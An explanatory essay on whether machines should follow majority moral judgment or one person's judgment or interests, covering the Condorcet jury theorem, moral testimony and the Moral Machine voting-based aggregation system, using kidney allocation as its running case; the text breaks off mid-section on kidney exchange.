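# Whose Moral Judgment Should a Machine Follow: Most People's or One Person's?

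## What are the possible answers, and what do they disagree about?

Machine ethics and AI alignment are overlapping fields that study how artificial systems should behave when a choice has moral weight, such as which posts a content filter removes, how an automated car drives, or which patient a hospital's software puts first. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) distinguish machine ethics, which tries to give a system explicit moral reasoning, from alignment, which mostly relies on human feedback to shape behaviour indirectly. Both approaches need a source of moral judgments, and people disagree about morality. One common proposal is to use what most people think. Another is to build the machine around one person, either by following that person's moral views or by looking after that person's good.

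Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, retell a case that a kidney transplant surgeon described to them. Someone woke him at 3 a.m. to tell him that a kidney donor had died in a car crash, and he had to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He had only a few minutes, because the chance of a successful transplant was falling, the staff needed to start preparing the patient, and he had to get to the hospital to operate. He was groggy and had no time to look at charts, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg presume that he liked some of his patients more than others.

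Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a statistical model that could help the surgeon. It learns from his choices in hundreds of test cases and then predicts what he would say if he were not ignorant, confused or biased. The surgeon still decides. He can be more confident if the prediction matches his judgment, and if it differs he has a reason to stop and think, or to ask the hospital's ethics committee if there is time. They think the public's values also matter to a hospital, partly because the public pays for public hospitals and partly because its moral concerns can differ from the experts' and still be valid.

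Suppose the surgeon must choose between a patient of 25 and a patient of 70 who match the donor equally well. The machine could report what most people would say. In *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?*, a survey of the German public, 50.7% of participants disagreed that younger patients should come before older ones for donor kidneys, 39.3% agreed, and the rest gave no informative answer. A machine that followed that majority would not give the 25-year-old priority for being younger. It could instead report what this surgeon would say on a better night, and he might well agree with the 39.3%. Or it could report what is best for one of the patients. Getting the kidney is presumably best for either of them, so this kind of machine makes more sense for a patient to use than for the surgeon, whom it can't help until somebody has picked the patient it serves.

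### Judgments, preferences and interests

A moral judgment is a person's verdict that an act or outcome is right, wrong, better or worse. A preference is what the person wants or would choose. A person's interests are what is good for them, whether or not they want it or judge it right.

What a person thinks is right, what she would choose, and what would benefit her most can all differ. For example, a woman of 74 on dialysis might be on the same waiting list as her brother and a boy of 18 from her unit. She thinks the next kidney ought to go to the boy, who has most of his life ahead of him. If the choice were hers, she would give it to her brother, but she would benefit most from getting it herself. A programmer would need to know which of the three to follow before using the instruction "Do what she thinks best."

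The woman is invented, but real patients talk similarly. *Interpretative Phenomenological Study Exploring Why People With Kidney Failure Say 'No'* reports interviews in which twelve participants felt that younger people deserved transplants more. One of them, Lynne, cancelled her transplant assessment because she didn't think she wanted a transplant and thought the doctor could be talking to somebody else. Her judgment about who deserved a transplant agreed with her own preference. But refusing was against her interests if a transplant would have given her a longer or better life, which is a medical question her refusal doesn't settle. Other patients argue from what they want. In *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*, a British study, a woman on the waiting list said that everybody should get an equal chance, since "just because you're older, you still want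 to live".

People's moral judgments about self-driving cars also differ from their preferences about which to buy. The experiments in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) asked participants to rate different ways of programming these cars. Participants praised a car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people, and they were happy to have such cars on the road. But when asked about buying one, they gave it significantly fewer points than a car that would swerve into one pedestrian to save ten. A carmaker who inferred these people's moral views from sales figures would conclude that they reject self-sacrificing cars, even though the same people would approve of those cars in an ethics survey.

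The gap between preferences and interests is probably the most familiar of the three. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) notes that people may want things that harm them because they don't know the effects, have an addiction, or discount the future too steeply. It also draws on the economist Amartya Sen's point that preferences adapt to circumstances. Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), describes people in lasting deprivation who trim their desires to what seems feasible, though they remain just as deprived. This makes some of the kidney interviews hard to interpret. A patient named Eifion said he didn't think he deserved a transplant and struggled to explain why. We can't tell from the transcript alone whether that was a sincere judgment about fairness or whether he had got used to expecting little.

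Moral judgments can also conflict with interests, which matters for anyone who hopes to settle ethics by promoting well-being. Gabriel points out that stealing may be in my interest, but that doesn't entitle me to steal. He makes the same point about groups. Punishing an innocent scapegoat might prevent violence and so serve a whole society's interests, but it could still be wrong.

Much of the engineering has gone ahead without these distinctions. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), existing efforts rely heavily on preferences. For instance, they give users what their clicks suggest they want, although a person can click on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that researchers still rarely deal explicitly with the difference between values and preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*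 (2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about those things and can stand in for them, but are a poor final target. If that is right, a designer still has to decide what a recorded choice is evidence of. Some philosophers, however, hold that well-being consists in getting what one desires. On a view like that, the 74-year-old's wish to see her brother get the kidney could itself be one of her interests.

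### Whose perspective, and what about it

People often describe the choice as one between majority opinion and the interests of the individual, which combines two questions. One is whether a machine should follow many people or one person, and the other is whether it should follow what they judge right or what is good for them. Someone who objects to majority opinion might object to following the crowd or to following opinion at all, and these objections would lead to different machines. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* separates the questions by asking whose preferences, goals or well-being a system should follow, and in what way. If we treat preferences as evidence and set them aside, combining the two questions gives four designs, shown here with what each would report to the surgeon.

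| | What counts is moral judgment | What counts is interests |
|---|---|---|
| Many people | Most people's judgments: the patient whom a majority would choose | Everyone's interests: the patient whose transplant is best for everyone affected, taken together |
| One person | One person's judgments: the patient whom this surgeon would choose | One person's interests: whatever is best for one particular patient |

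The surgeon's model follows one person's judgments. If several such models voted, the machine would follow most people's judgments instead. Members of the same research group have suggested this. Slides by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2023) quote a 2017 paper he wrote with Sinnott-Armstrong and others, which proposes letting models of several people's moral values vote over the options. A machine that serves everyone's interests would need estimates of how much each patient stands to gain or lose, and a rule for trading one patient's gain against another's loss. Once running, it would not need anybody's moral opinion. An assistant that a patient uses to prepare for a transplant assessment would be a natural example of a machine that serves one person's interests, though it might disadvantage the other patients on the list.

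Many proposals don't fit neatly in the table. *Justice After Identity* (2026) considers five candidates for what a model should stand for: average opinion, expert judgment, democratic consensus, fundamental rights, and the interests of the most vulnerable. Average opinion and democratic consensus both belong with the judgments of many people, though they may need quite different procedures. Expert judgment falls between the judgments of many people and the judgment of one. The interests of the most vulnerable are a version of everyone's interests that gives some people extra weight. Fundamental rights don't fit anywhere, because a right typically limits what any of the four designs may do to a person, regardless of the totals.

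The designs can also agree. A well-informed surgeon who believes kidneys should go wherever they do the most good will give the same answers as a machine designed to serve everyone's interests. Most people presumably also give some weight to who would benefit when they judge who should get a kidney. The designs still differ in what counts as a mistake. If the majority misjudges how long patients live after a transplant, a machine designed to report raw majority opinion works as intended when it repeats that error, but a machine designed to serve everyone's interests fails if it uses the same wrong figures.

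Sen gives two reasons why a vote would not serve everyone's interests, even if each voter looks after their own. Voting leaves out people who don't vote, though their well-being matters as much as anyone's. And a ballot records how a voter ranks the options, with no direct way to compare how much is at stake for different voters. For example, if three patients each vote for their own good, a policy that gives two of them an extra month of life and takes ten years from the third passes by two to one. Sen also considers people dividing a cake when each cares only about her own slice. Majority rule is then thoroughly inconsistent. With three people, any division can be outvoted, because whoever holds a slice can lose it to the other two. He regards voting as entirely natural for elections and committee decisions, but unsuitable for measuring how well off a society is. The Stanford Encyclopedia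 of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, an overview of the field that studies collective decisions, makes the same division, with separate sections on preferences, welfare and judgments.

### Combining people and combining considerations

"Aggregation" has two meanings in this literature, which Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish with working definitions. Social aggregation combines the judgments or preferences of several people into one verdict. Moral aggregation combines several morally relevant considerations, such as duties, rights and consequences, into one evaluation of an option.

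Their running example is a content filter that must decide whether to remove a post containing the photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The picture shows a naked child, is a historically important document of war, and is in the public domain. In a toy scoring, removing the post does well on protecting children, badly on preserving history, and is neutral on public access. Leaving it up does badly on protecting children and well on the other two. If the filter counts favourable marks, leaving the post up wins two to one. A designer could instead let the most decisive consideration settle each option's score, and in the example both options then come out negative. Both methods are moral aggregation, since neither consults a second person. Social aggregation would start only when several people had reached their own verdicts and the filter had to combine them.

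The same distinction applies to the kidney case. A surgeon who weighs one patient's longer wait against another's better prospects is doing moral aggregation, and a machine that follows only him has no social aggregation to do. A machine that follows most people's judgments takes in many such verdicts, each of which already reflects one person's weighing. A machine that serves everyone's interests does moral aggregation on Kevin Baum and Slavkovik's definitions, because it combines what is good for people rather than what they think. This design is the easiest to misclassify, since adding up across many people sounds social.

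The other set of terms comes from a different Baum, Seth Baum, who argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that anyone who wants a machine to follow society's views must make three choices. The first, standing, is who counts. A self-driving car that learns how fast to go from its occupants gives no standing to the people outside who live with the pollution. The second, measurement, is how to find out each person's views. An environmentalist who drives fast will get a fast car if the software copies her driving, but an energy-efficient one if it asks her how she ought to drive. The third, aggregation, is how to combine the individual views into one. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from every interaction, so a vocal minority who kept talking to it taught it to be obscene. Baum argues that designers have to make these choices before the machine starts to learn, because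 any process that could make them later would already have some answer built in. He compares this to women's suffrage in the United States, where women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. His later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds the concern that people may manipulate these three choices to get the machine they want.

He developed the terms for machines that follow society, but most of the scheme also applies to the other designs. For a machine that serves everyone's interests, someone must still decide whose interests those are and find out what is good for people who can't or won't say. In the surgeon's model, only one man has standing, so there are no other people's views to combine. Measurement is still necessary and may be the hardest part, because the choice the surgeon makes at 3 a.m. may not match the choices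 he makes in hundreds of test cases, though all of them are his own.

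## Why should a machine follow what most people judge right?

Seth Baum lists three reasons for building a machine that follows society's moral views. The first is fairness, since people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and a few programmers shouldn't impose their own morality on everybody who has to live with the machine. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, as saying that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The second is abstention, which lets a designer who would rather not decide ethical questions leave them to society. The third is the wisdom of crowds. If many people bring different insights to a moral question, their combined answer may be better than one person's.

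A hospital that polled the public about who should get kidneys could appeal to all three. But Baum points out a tension between fairness and the wisdom of crowds. Anyone who thinks the crowd gets better results needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd. Otherwise the claim would only be that most people's views do well according to most people's views, which is true of any crowd. Suppose the hospital's standard is that a kidney should go wherever it adds the most years of life. Then the hospital has already taken a side on a moral question, which a fair procedure should avoid. If the public voted for something else, a manager who cared about fairness would follow the vote, while one who wanted more years of life would ignore it.

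Baum may overstate this a little. A trial jury can be useful even though none of the jurors knows beforehand whether the defendant did it. A designer could likewise believe that there is a correct answer about the kidney without knowing what it is, and treat people's votes as evidence. She would be assuming that people tend to find the answer, but she wouldn't have picked it for them.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

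The usual argument that votes can be good evidence comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published it in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct whatever the voters think. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, so finding out that one of them was right doesn't change the probability that another was. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

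$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and the formula adds up the probabilities of every result in which they outnumber the rest. Under these conditions, the majority's probability of being right increases as the group grows, approaching 1.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) gives the example of jurors who are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of three such jurors is right 64.8% of the time, and accuracy rises quickly as the group grows. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (2009) calls this the theorem's "dark side".

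| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The surgeon usually has more than two patients to choose from, but that isn't a serious problem for the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a similar result holds when the option with the most votes wins. Each voter can then be right less than half the time, as long as they are more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one.

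The theorem is a reason to poll a large group, but whether that group should be the public is a separate question. A poll of 1,001 members of the public who are each right only 55% of the time would reach the correct decision by majority about 99.9% of the time, compared with about 92% for an ethics committee of 11 people who are each right 70% of the time. But Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that people who favour experts can use the theorem too. They could poll 101 ethicists instead of 11, and if each of those were also right 70% of the time, their majority would be right even more often than the public's.

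### Mistakes that people share

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) argues that a machine that learns ethics from people might be more moral than any individual, because combining many people's views may cancel out "idiosyncratic moral mistakes". This wisdom-of-crowds argument responds to the worry that such a machine could at best be as moral as a human.

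A vote tends to correct idiosyncratic mistakes, but not mistakes that most of the voters share. If one surgeon passes over a patient because the two of them once had an argument, other surgeons have no reason to do the same, and a vote among them would probably correct his mistake. But if they all trained from a textbook that underestimated how well older patients do after a transplant, they would all tend to make the same mistake, and adding a hundred more surgeons with the same training wouldn't correct it.

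The textbook breaks Condorcet's independence condition even if the surgeons never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other's votes, but that those votes can still have common causes, such as shared evidence or concepts. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that the others have been misled too.

A shared background can make a majority much less reliable. Suppose it helps people on three quarters of moral questions, where each person is right 70% of the time, and misleads them on the rest, where each is right only 30% of the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority of 101 people will be right on almost all of the first group of questions and wrong on almost all of the others, so it will be right about 75% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if their errors were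 independent. A majority of a million people would also be right about 75% of the time.

Influence between voters can do even more damage. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe a model in which each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader. Suppose everyone, including the leader, would otherwise be right 60% of the time. If each voter copies the leader more than one time in six, adding voters no longer makes the majority almost certain to be right. If they copy one time in five, each has only a 48% chance of being right when the leader is wrong, so a very large crowd will almost certainly be wrong too. The crowd is then about as reliable as the leader alone.

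Majorities have made serious mistakes on moral questions. In 1959, nearly a million Swiss men voted on whether women should be able to vote in national elections, and about two-thirds voted no. Few people would defend that result now, and Swiss men reversed it by a similar margin in 1971. If each man in 1959 had been independently right even 51% of the time, a wrong majority among so many would have been practically impossible. So if the result was wrong, at least one of Condorcet's conditions must have failed, and probably both did. The voters had grown up with similar ideas about women and politics, and all of them belonged to the group that would have to share its power. Some may have voted for what they wanted rather than what they thought was right, and there is no way to tell from the ballots. Including more men wouldn't have solved these problems, and although including women might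 have, it would have meant letting them vote on whether they should have the vote.

Dietrich and Spiekermann mention an argument that people are unlikely to be systematically wrong. Someone who discovers that they are wrong more often than right can normally fix this by reversing all their judgments, so systematic error shouldn't last. This seems plausible for weather forecasts, where people soon find out whether they were right. It is less convincing for moral judgments, because the Swiss voters had no known correct answers to check theirs against.

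A majority's judgment still has some value as evidence. In the example of the misleading questions, the group was right 75% of the time, while each member was right only 60% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the idea that huge groups are infallible, but they argue that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones if the voters are similarly competent and helpful circumstances are more common than misleading ones. It is hard to check whether these conditions hold for a particular moral question. A designer who relies on majority judgment would at least want to ask people with different backgrounds, since they are less likely to share the same mistakes.

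### What would make the majority right?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that moral questions have correct answers. Whether they do is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are about and whether any of them are true. The appeal to the wisdom of crowds relies on a fairly definite answer. If there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anybody thinks, votes can be evidence of it, just as jurors' votes are evidence of guilt.

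Steingrüber and Kevin Baum think this is awkward for supporters of democratic machines. One of the main motives for letting people vote on a machine's values is that we aren't sure whether moral questions have objective answers, but someone who defends the vote with Condorcet's theorem has to assume that they do. She could remain unsure and use the theorem conditionally, reasoning that the majority will probably get the answers right if they exist, and that voting does no harm if they don't. That seems consistent to me only if she has some other reason to follow the vote when there are no objective answers.

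Alternatively, people's attitudes might make things right or wrong. On the simplest version of this view, whatever most people in a society approve of is right in that society. Then the majority can't be mistaken, and a larger poll is useful only because it measures opinion more precisely. But it is hard to decide whose attitudes count. In 1959 the answer to the Swiss question might have depended on whether women's attitudes counted as well as men's. If only men's counted, campaigners for women's suffrage were wrong until enough men agreed with them, which is hard to believe. If each person's attitudes instead determine what is right for that person, the surgeon has no reason to consult a survey of the German public except to predict how people will react.

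More careful versions of this view allow that most people can be wrong. Constructivists hold that people in some way make moral facts, for example through principles they have come to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems can apply to such facts if they exist before the vote. When Swiss men voted against women's suffrage in 1959, Swiss society may already have been committed to treating citizens as equals. If so, the voters misjudged what their own principles required. A designer who takes this view should ask people what their shared principles imply and expect them to be wrong sometimes.

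The fairness argument doesn't need moral truth of this kind. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum explain that when we can't show that a rule is correct, we may still be able to justify it politically by giving the people who live under it a say. They think this matters most when a machine coerces people. For instance, an assistant might refuse to buy meat because of someone else's moral views. The refusal hardly coerces a user who can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, but it would coerce her if everyone had to shop through that assistant. By this test, a kidney allocation system needs political justification more than most software does, because a patient who dislikes its rules usually can't get a kidney elsewhere.

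Even this argument assumes that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it, and Steingrüber and Kevin Baum admit that this is in tension with being uncertain about morality in general. They suggest that we might be more certain about coercion than about other moral questions, which seems reasonable. They also describe a rival way to handle the uncertainty, defended by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in which we estimate how likely each moral theory is to be true and then choose the option with the highest expected moral value across all of them. A committee of experts could apply that rule without holding a vote, but supporters of democracy would presumably deny that the result justifies coercing people who had no say.

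### Deferring to other people about morality

Even if a majority were reliable, should anyone act on its moral verdict just because it is the majority's? Philosophers discuss this as a question about moral testimony, which means learning what is right by being told. Most of us take a stranger's word about train times, but it seems odd to become a vegetarian only because a stranger said that eating meat is wrong. Hills (2013) reviews several explanations in *Moral Testimony*. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony can't pass it on. Perhaps we should seek moral understanding, which involves grasping why something is right or wrong. Relying on others may also damage our character.

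The main argument for deferring, made in *Moral Deference*, is that we ought to minimise our risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. Deferring to somebody who is more likely to be right can therefore be morally required, however fishy it feels. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2019) takes a middle position. It says that working out the answer for yourself would be better, but that you should almost always defer if this would be burdensome and you would otherwise probably do something wrong. A philosophy blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), makes a similar reply to Hills, arguing that testimony may give us knowledge without understanding, but ignoring it wouldn't necessarily help us understand more. The debate remains open. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends moderate pessimism about moral testimony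 but rejects the main existing arguments for it, including those from understanding and virtue.

The complaint about understanding applies especially to polls. A colleague who tells the surgeon not to favour the younger patient can explain why, and the surgeon can argue back. If the surgeon knows only the result of a survey, the only reason he can give the patient who doesn't get the kidney is that more people sided with the other patient. Still, he may not have time for anything better at 3 a.m. When nobody consults the machine, as with a filter that quietly removes posts, it is less clear whose understanding or character would suffer.

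The argument from risk works only if the adviser is more reliable than the person who defers, so it can't show by itself that anyone should defer to a majority. Respecting a patient's choice about her own treatment is different, since it doesn't depend on her being right. The surgeon could also treat the poll as evidence without deferring to it. If 90% of people disagree with him, he has a reason to check whether he missed something. The much closer split in the German survey gives him less reason to check.

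### Can a poll make the choice for the designers?

The abstention argument assumes only that designers can hand over the moral question without answering it themselves, so the majority needn't be wise. But designers can't fully hand it over. Hospital programmers who want to take no position on whether age should matter in allocating kidneys would still have to decide whether to poll the general public or only patients on the waiting list (standing), whether to ask about age directly or describe two patients (measurement), and whether to count people who give no clear answer (aggregation). Each of these decisions could change who gets a kidney.

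Kevin Baum and Slavkovik conclude that combining people's judgments "merely relocates" moral choices, often to places where they are harder to see. Anyone who reads a programmer's code can find the rule "prefer the younger patient", but if she makes a similar choice through the wording of a question, she may not notice it herself. Seth Baum's later paper on manipulation reports that the researcher Mahendra Prasad calls the need for such choices the "democratic imposition problem". The paper also gives loaded questions as one way for a designer to get the result she wants.

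A loaded question also undermines the wisdom of crowds. Conitzer and colleagues note that the wording of a problem, and even the order in which several problems appear, can significantly change people's answers. Since everyone in a poll usually sees the same wording, a slanted question pushes many respondents in the same direction, and a bigger sample doesn't correct the error.

The better defence of polling is that it can reduce how far designers impose their own moral views. Seth Baum grants this, but he argues that following society can do no more, so designers can't justify polling by claiming to impose nothing. I think the reduction may be enough for many purposes. Programmers who decide every kidney case themselves control every result. If they instead draw a random sample, ask a plain question and count the answers, they make only a few choices and often can't predict the result. The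 researchers behind Delphi, a system that learns from crowdsourced moral judgments, gave a similar reason for avoiding a top-down design. In a passage that Steingrüber and Kevin Baum quote, they wrote that imposing their own principles is "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone".

The alternatives to a poll also involve moral choices. A machine that maximises well-being needs a decision on standing, meaning whose well-being counts, and Seth Baum says such decisions can matter more than whether the machine follows society at all. The moral choices built into a poll are therefore a poor reason to prefer a moral theory that the designers picked, though they are a good reason to publish those choices. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik recommend stating a procedure's assumptions and keeping it open to scrutiny and revision. A hospital could publish its questions, sample and counting rule before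 collecting any answers, and run the poll again if patients found a question unfair.

This defence is weaker when the designers can predict the answers and stand to gain from them. It also faces what Steingrüber and Kevin Baum call a bootstrapping problem. If the vote is supposed to justify the machine's rules, something else has to justify the rules of the vote, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject the voting rules for reasons other than losing. Perhaps a defender can reasonably ask only that more of the affected people could accept the procedure than could accept the programmers deciding for them.

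## How is a collective moral verdict computed?

A poll covers only the cases included in it. A hospital could ask the public to choose between a few dozen pairs of patients, but its surgeons would soon face a pair that wasn't in the survey, and there is no time to poll anyone when a self-driving car's brakes fail. So a machine that follows most people's judgments has to predict what people would say about new cases and then combine the predictions into one answer.

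Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that does this for self-driving cars. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, each of which kills one group and spares another. The site's question is "What should the self-driving car do?", so the answers are moral judgments, although Noothigattu and colleagues call them preferences. Altogether 1,303,778 visitors made 18,254,285 comparisons, or about 14 each. The system has four steps:

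1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model to each person's answers, which predicts how that person would compare any two outcomes.
3. Merge all these models into one summary model.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, use the summary model to estimate how the voters would rank the outcomes, and apply a voting rule to the rankings.

The third step saves time, since a car has a split second to decide and can't consult 1.3 million models. The fourth applies only if the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do.

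### A model for each voter

The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty are counts of each type of character, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The other three are the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that some of these features, including gender and profession, are contentious.

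For each voter they use the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone and the statistician Frederick Mosteller developed for comparisons between pairs. An option's utility for a voter is a weighted sum of its features plus some random noise:

$$U_x=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots+\beta_dx_d+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\left(0,\tfrac12\right)$$

Here the *x*'s are the features of the option, the *β*'s are the voter's weights, and *ε* is normal noise with variance one half, drawn separately for each option. The voter picks whichever option has the higher utility. The difference between two independent noise terms has variance 1, so the probability that the voter picks *x* over *z* is

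$$P(x\succ z)=\Phi\big(\beta\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the weighted sums are equal, the voter picks each option half the time. If *x* is ahead by 1, the voter picks it 84% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

For example, suppose that there are only three features: how many people the car spares, how many of those are children, and how many are pedestrians crossing legally. Option A spares three adult passengers, so its features are (3, 0, 0). Option B spares two pedestrians crossing on a green light, one of them a child, so its features are (2, 1, 2). Three voters have these weights:

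| | Weight per person | Extra per child | Extra per legal crosser | Utility of A before noise | Utility of B before noise | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 62% |
| Voter 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 58% |
| Voter 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 8% |
| Summary model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 38% |

Each weight in the summary model is the average of the voters' corresponding weights. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that averaging the weights brings the summary model's utilities as close as possible to the average of the voters' utilities, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions.

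The summary model gives B the higher utility, so the car chooses B, even though A would win by two to one if each voter cast one vote for the option they are more likely to pick. Voters 1 and 2 favour A by only 0.3 and 0.2, while Voter 3 favours B by 1.4, so the one large difference outweighs the two small ones when they are averaged.

The model assumes the same amount of noise for every voter, so the more closely a voter's answers follow the features, the larger that voter's weights. It therefore can't show that Voter 3 cares more than the others. Somebody who always spares the child without much thought will pull the average further than somebody who agonises over each case and usually spares the child.

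### Why the choice of voting rule seems not to matter

The fourth step needs a voting rule, and common rules can produce different winners from the same rankings. Plurality counts how often each option is ranked first. The Borda count gives each option points according to its place in each ranking, and the Copeland rule counts how many other options it beats in head-to-head majority votes. Noothigattu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 appears to remove the need to choose among these rules.

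Let *A* now be the set of available options, and let $\mu_x$ be the average utility of option *x* in the summary model, which is its weighted sum before noise. Because of the noise, the model gives every possible ranking of the options some probability. Write $\Pi(A)$ for these probabilities, which the system treats as the shares of voters who hold each ranking. A voting rule *f* takes the shares and returns a winner, or several if there is a tie. The theorem covers any rule that ignores who the voters are and meets two further conditions. A monotonic rule never makes a winner lose because some voters moved it up their rankings, nor lets a losing option win because they did. A neutral rule treats all options alike, so swapping their names just swaps their names in the result. For every such rule,

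$$a\in\arg\max_{x\in A}\mu_x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a\in f(\Pi(A))$$

In words, the option with the highest average utility always wins or ties for the win. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all meet the conditions.

The proof relies on the noise being the same for every option. If *a* has a higher average utility than *b*, then any ranking that puts *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. So *a* has at least as much support as *b* by any measure a voting rule could use. A rule could select *b* and not *a* only by favouring *b* for its name or penalising *a* for its extra support, and the two conditions rule out both.

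The car calculates one weighted sum for each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest, so it doesn't need to run a vote. Under the Borda and Copeland rules, its choices are also stable, which means that dropping some losing options never changes the winner. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend the theorem to more voting rules and other kinds of noise. They suggest that a designer can justify the machine's decisions by citing the good properties of all these rules.

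That suggestion seems too generous, because the voting rules are applied to rankings from the summary model rather than to the voters' own rankings. The model describes an imaginary population whose members all have the same weights and differ only by noise. In the example, 62% of this population prefers B, so every rule in the theorem picks B. If the same rules counted one vote from each of the three actual voters, they would pick A. The rules agree only because averaging has already removed the disagreement among voters that could have led them to different choices. Suppose half of the voters always want to spare passengers and the other half pedestrians, with equal and opposite weights. The average weight is then zero, and the summary model describes a public that is indifferent between the two.

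So the important choice comes in the third step, where the system in effect adopts the rule "pick the option with the highest average fitted utility". This rule is reasonable and has a long history in ethics, but a designer still has to argue for it. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) stress that averaging weights differs from averaging votes on outcomes, and find that under some assumptions averaging weights gives a minority less than its proportional share of disputed cases.

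### How accurate is the system?

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the second step on simulated voters with known true weights. With 20 voters, ten features and five options, they compared the winner under the fitted weights with the winner under the true ones. The two matched 84.3% of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%.

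The Moral Machine models were fitted to far less data, with about 14 answers per voter for 23 features. Many different sets of weights would typically reproduce all of a voter's answers, so the individual models must be rough. Noothigattu and colleagues concede this, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out when the system combines so many voters' models. That is plausible for careless clicks but not for errors that visitors share.

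Noothigattu and colleagues then tested the third step on the real data, using 3,000 test dilemmas. To find the expected winner in each, they repeatedly picked a voter at random, drew a ranking from that voter's fitted model, and applied the Borda count to the results. The summary model picked the expected winner 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. These percentages measure how little the choice changes when the system merges the fitted models, not how often the car would do what most visitors want. They say they couldn't test the latter because nobody knows what all 1.3 million visitors would choose in a new dilemma.

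The test would not count the summary model's choice of B in the three-voter example as a mistake. Votes drawn at random from those three models go to A about 43% of the time, so the expected winner is B.

Data from other people can improve a model of an individual. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, assume that the weights of people in one group, such as a country, are spread around a group average, so data about one member helps to predict the others' answers. They fitted their model to eight Moral Machine answers per person and predicted the next five. Predictions improved as they added people, up to 128, while a model that treated each person separately didn't improve. But each person's model now partly reflects what other people think, which matters if the point was to let individuals vote.

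The other remedy is to ask more questions. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that had to decide which organisations should get donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees took part, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. Their models predicted individual comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy. This figure is more convincing than 98.2% because it compares predictions with people's actual answers.

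Even with better models, someone has to decide who gets a vote. Moral Machine gave one to anyone who visited its website. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) reuses the data but treats countries as the voters. It fits one set of 24 weights to each country's answers and drops countries with too little data or poorly fitting models, which leaves 137. A visitor from a country with few participants then has much more influence than one from a country with many.

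### Scores for kidney patients

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used people's moral judgments much more narrowly, only to break ties. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible living donor swap donors with each other. Algorithms search for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant, and often several sets tie for the most.

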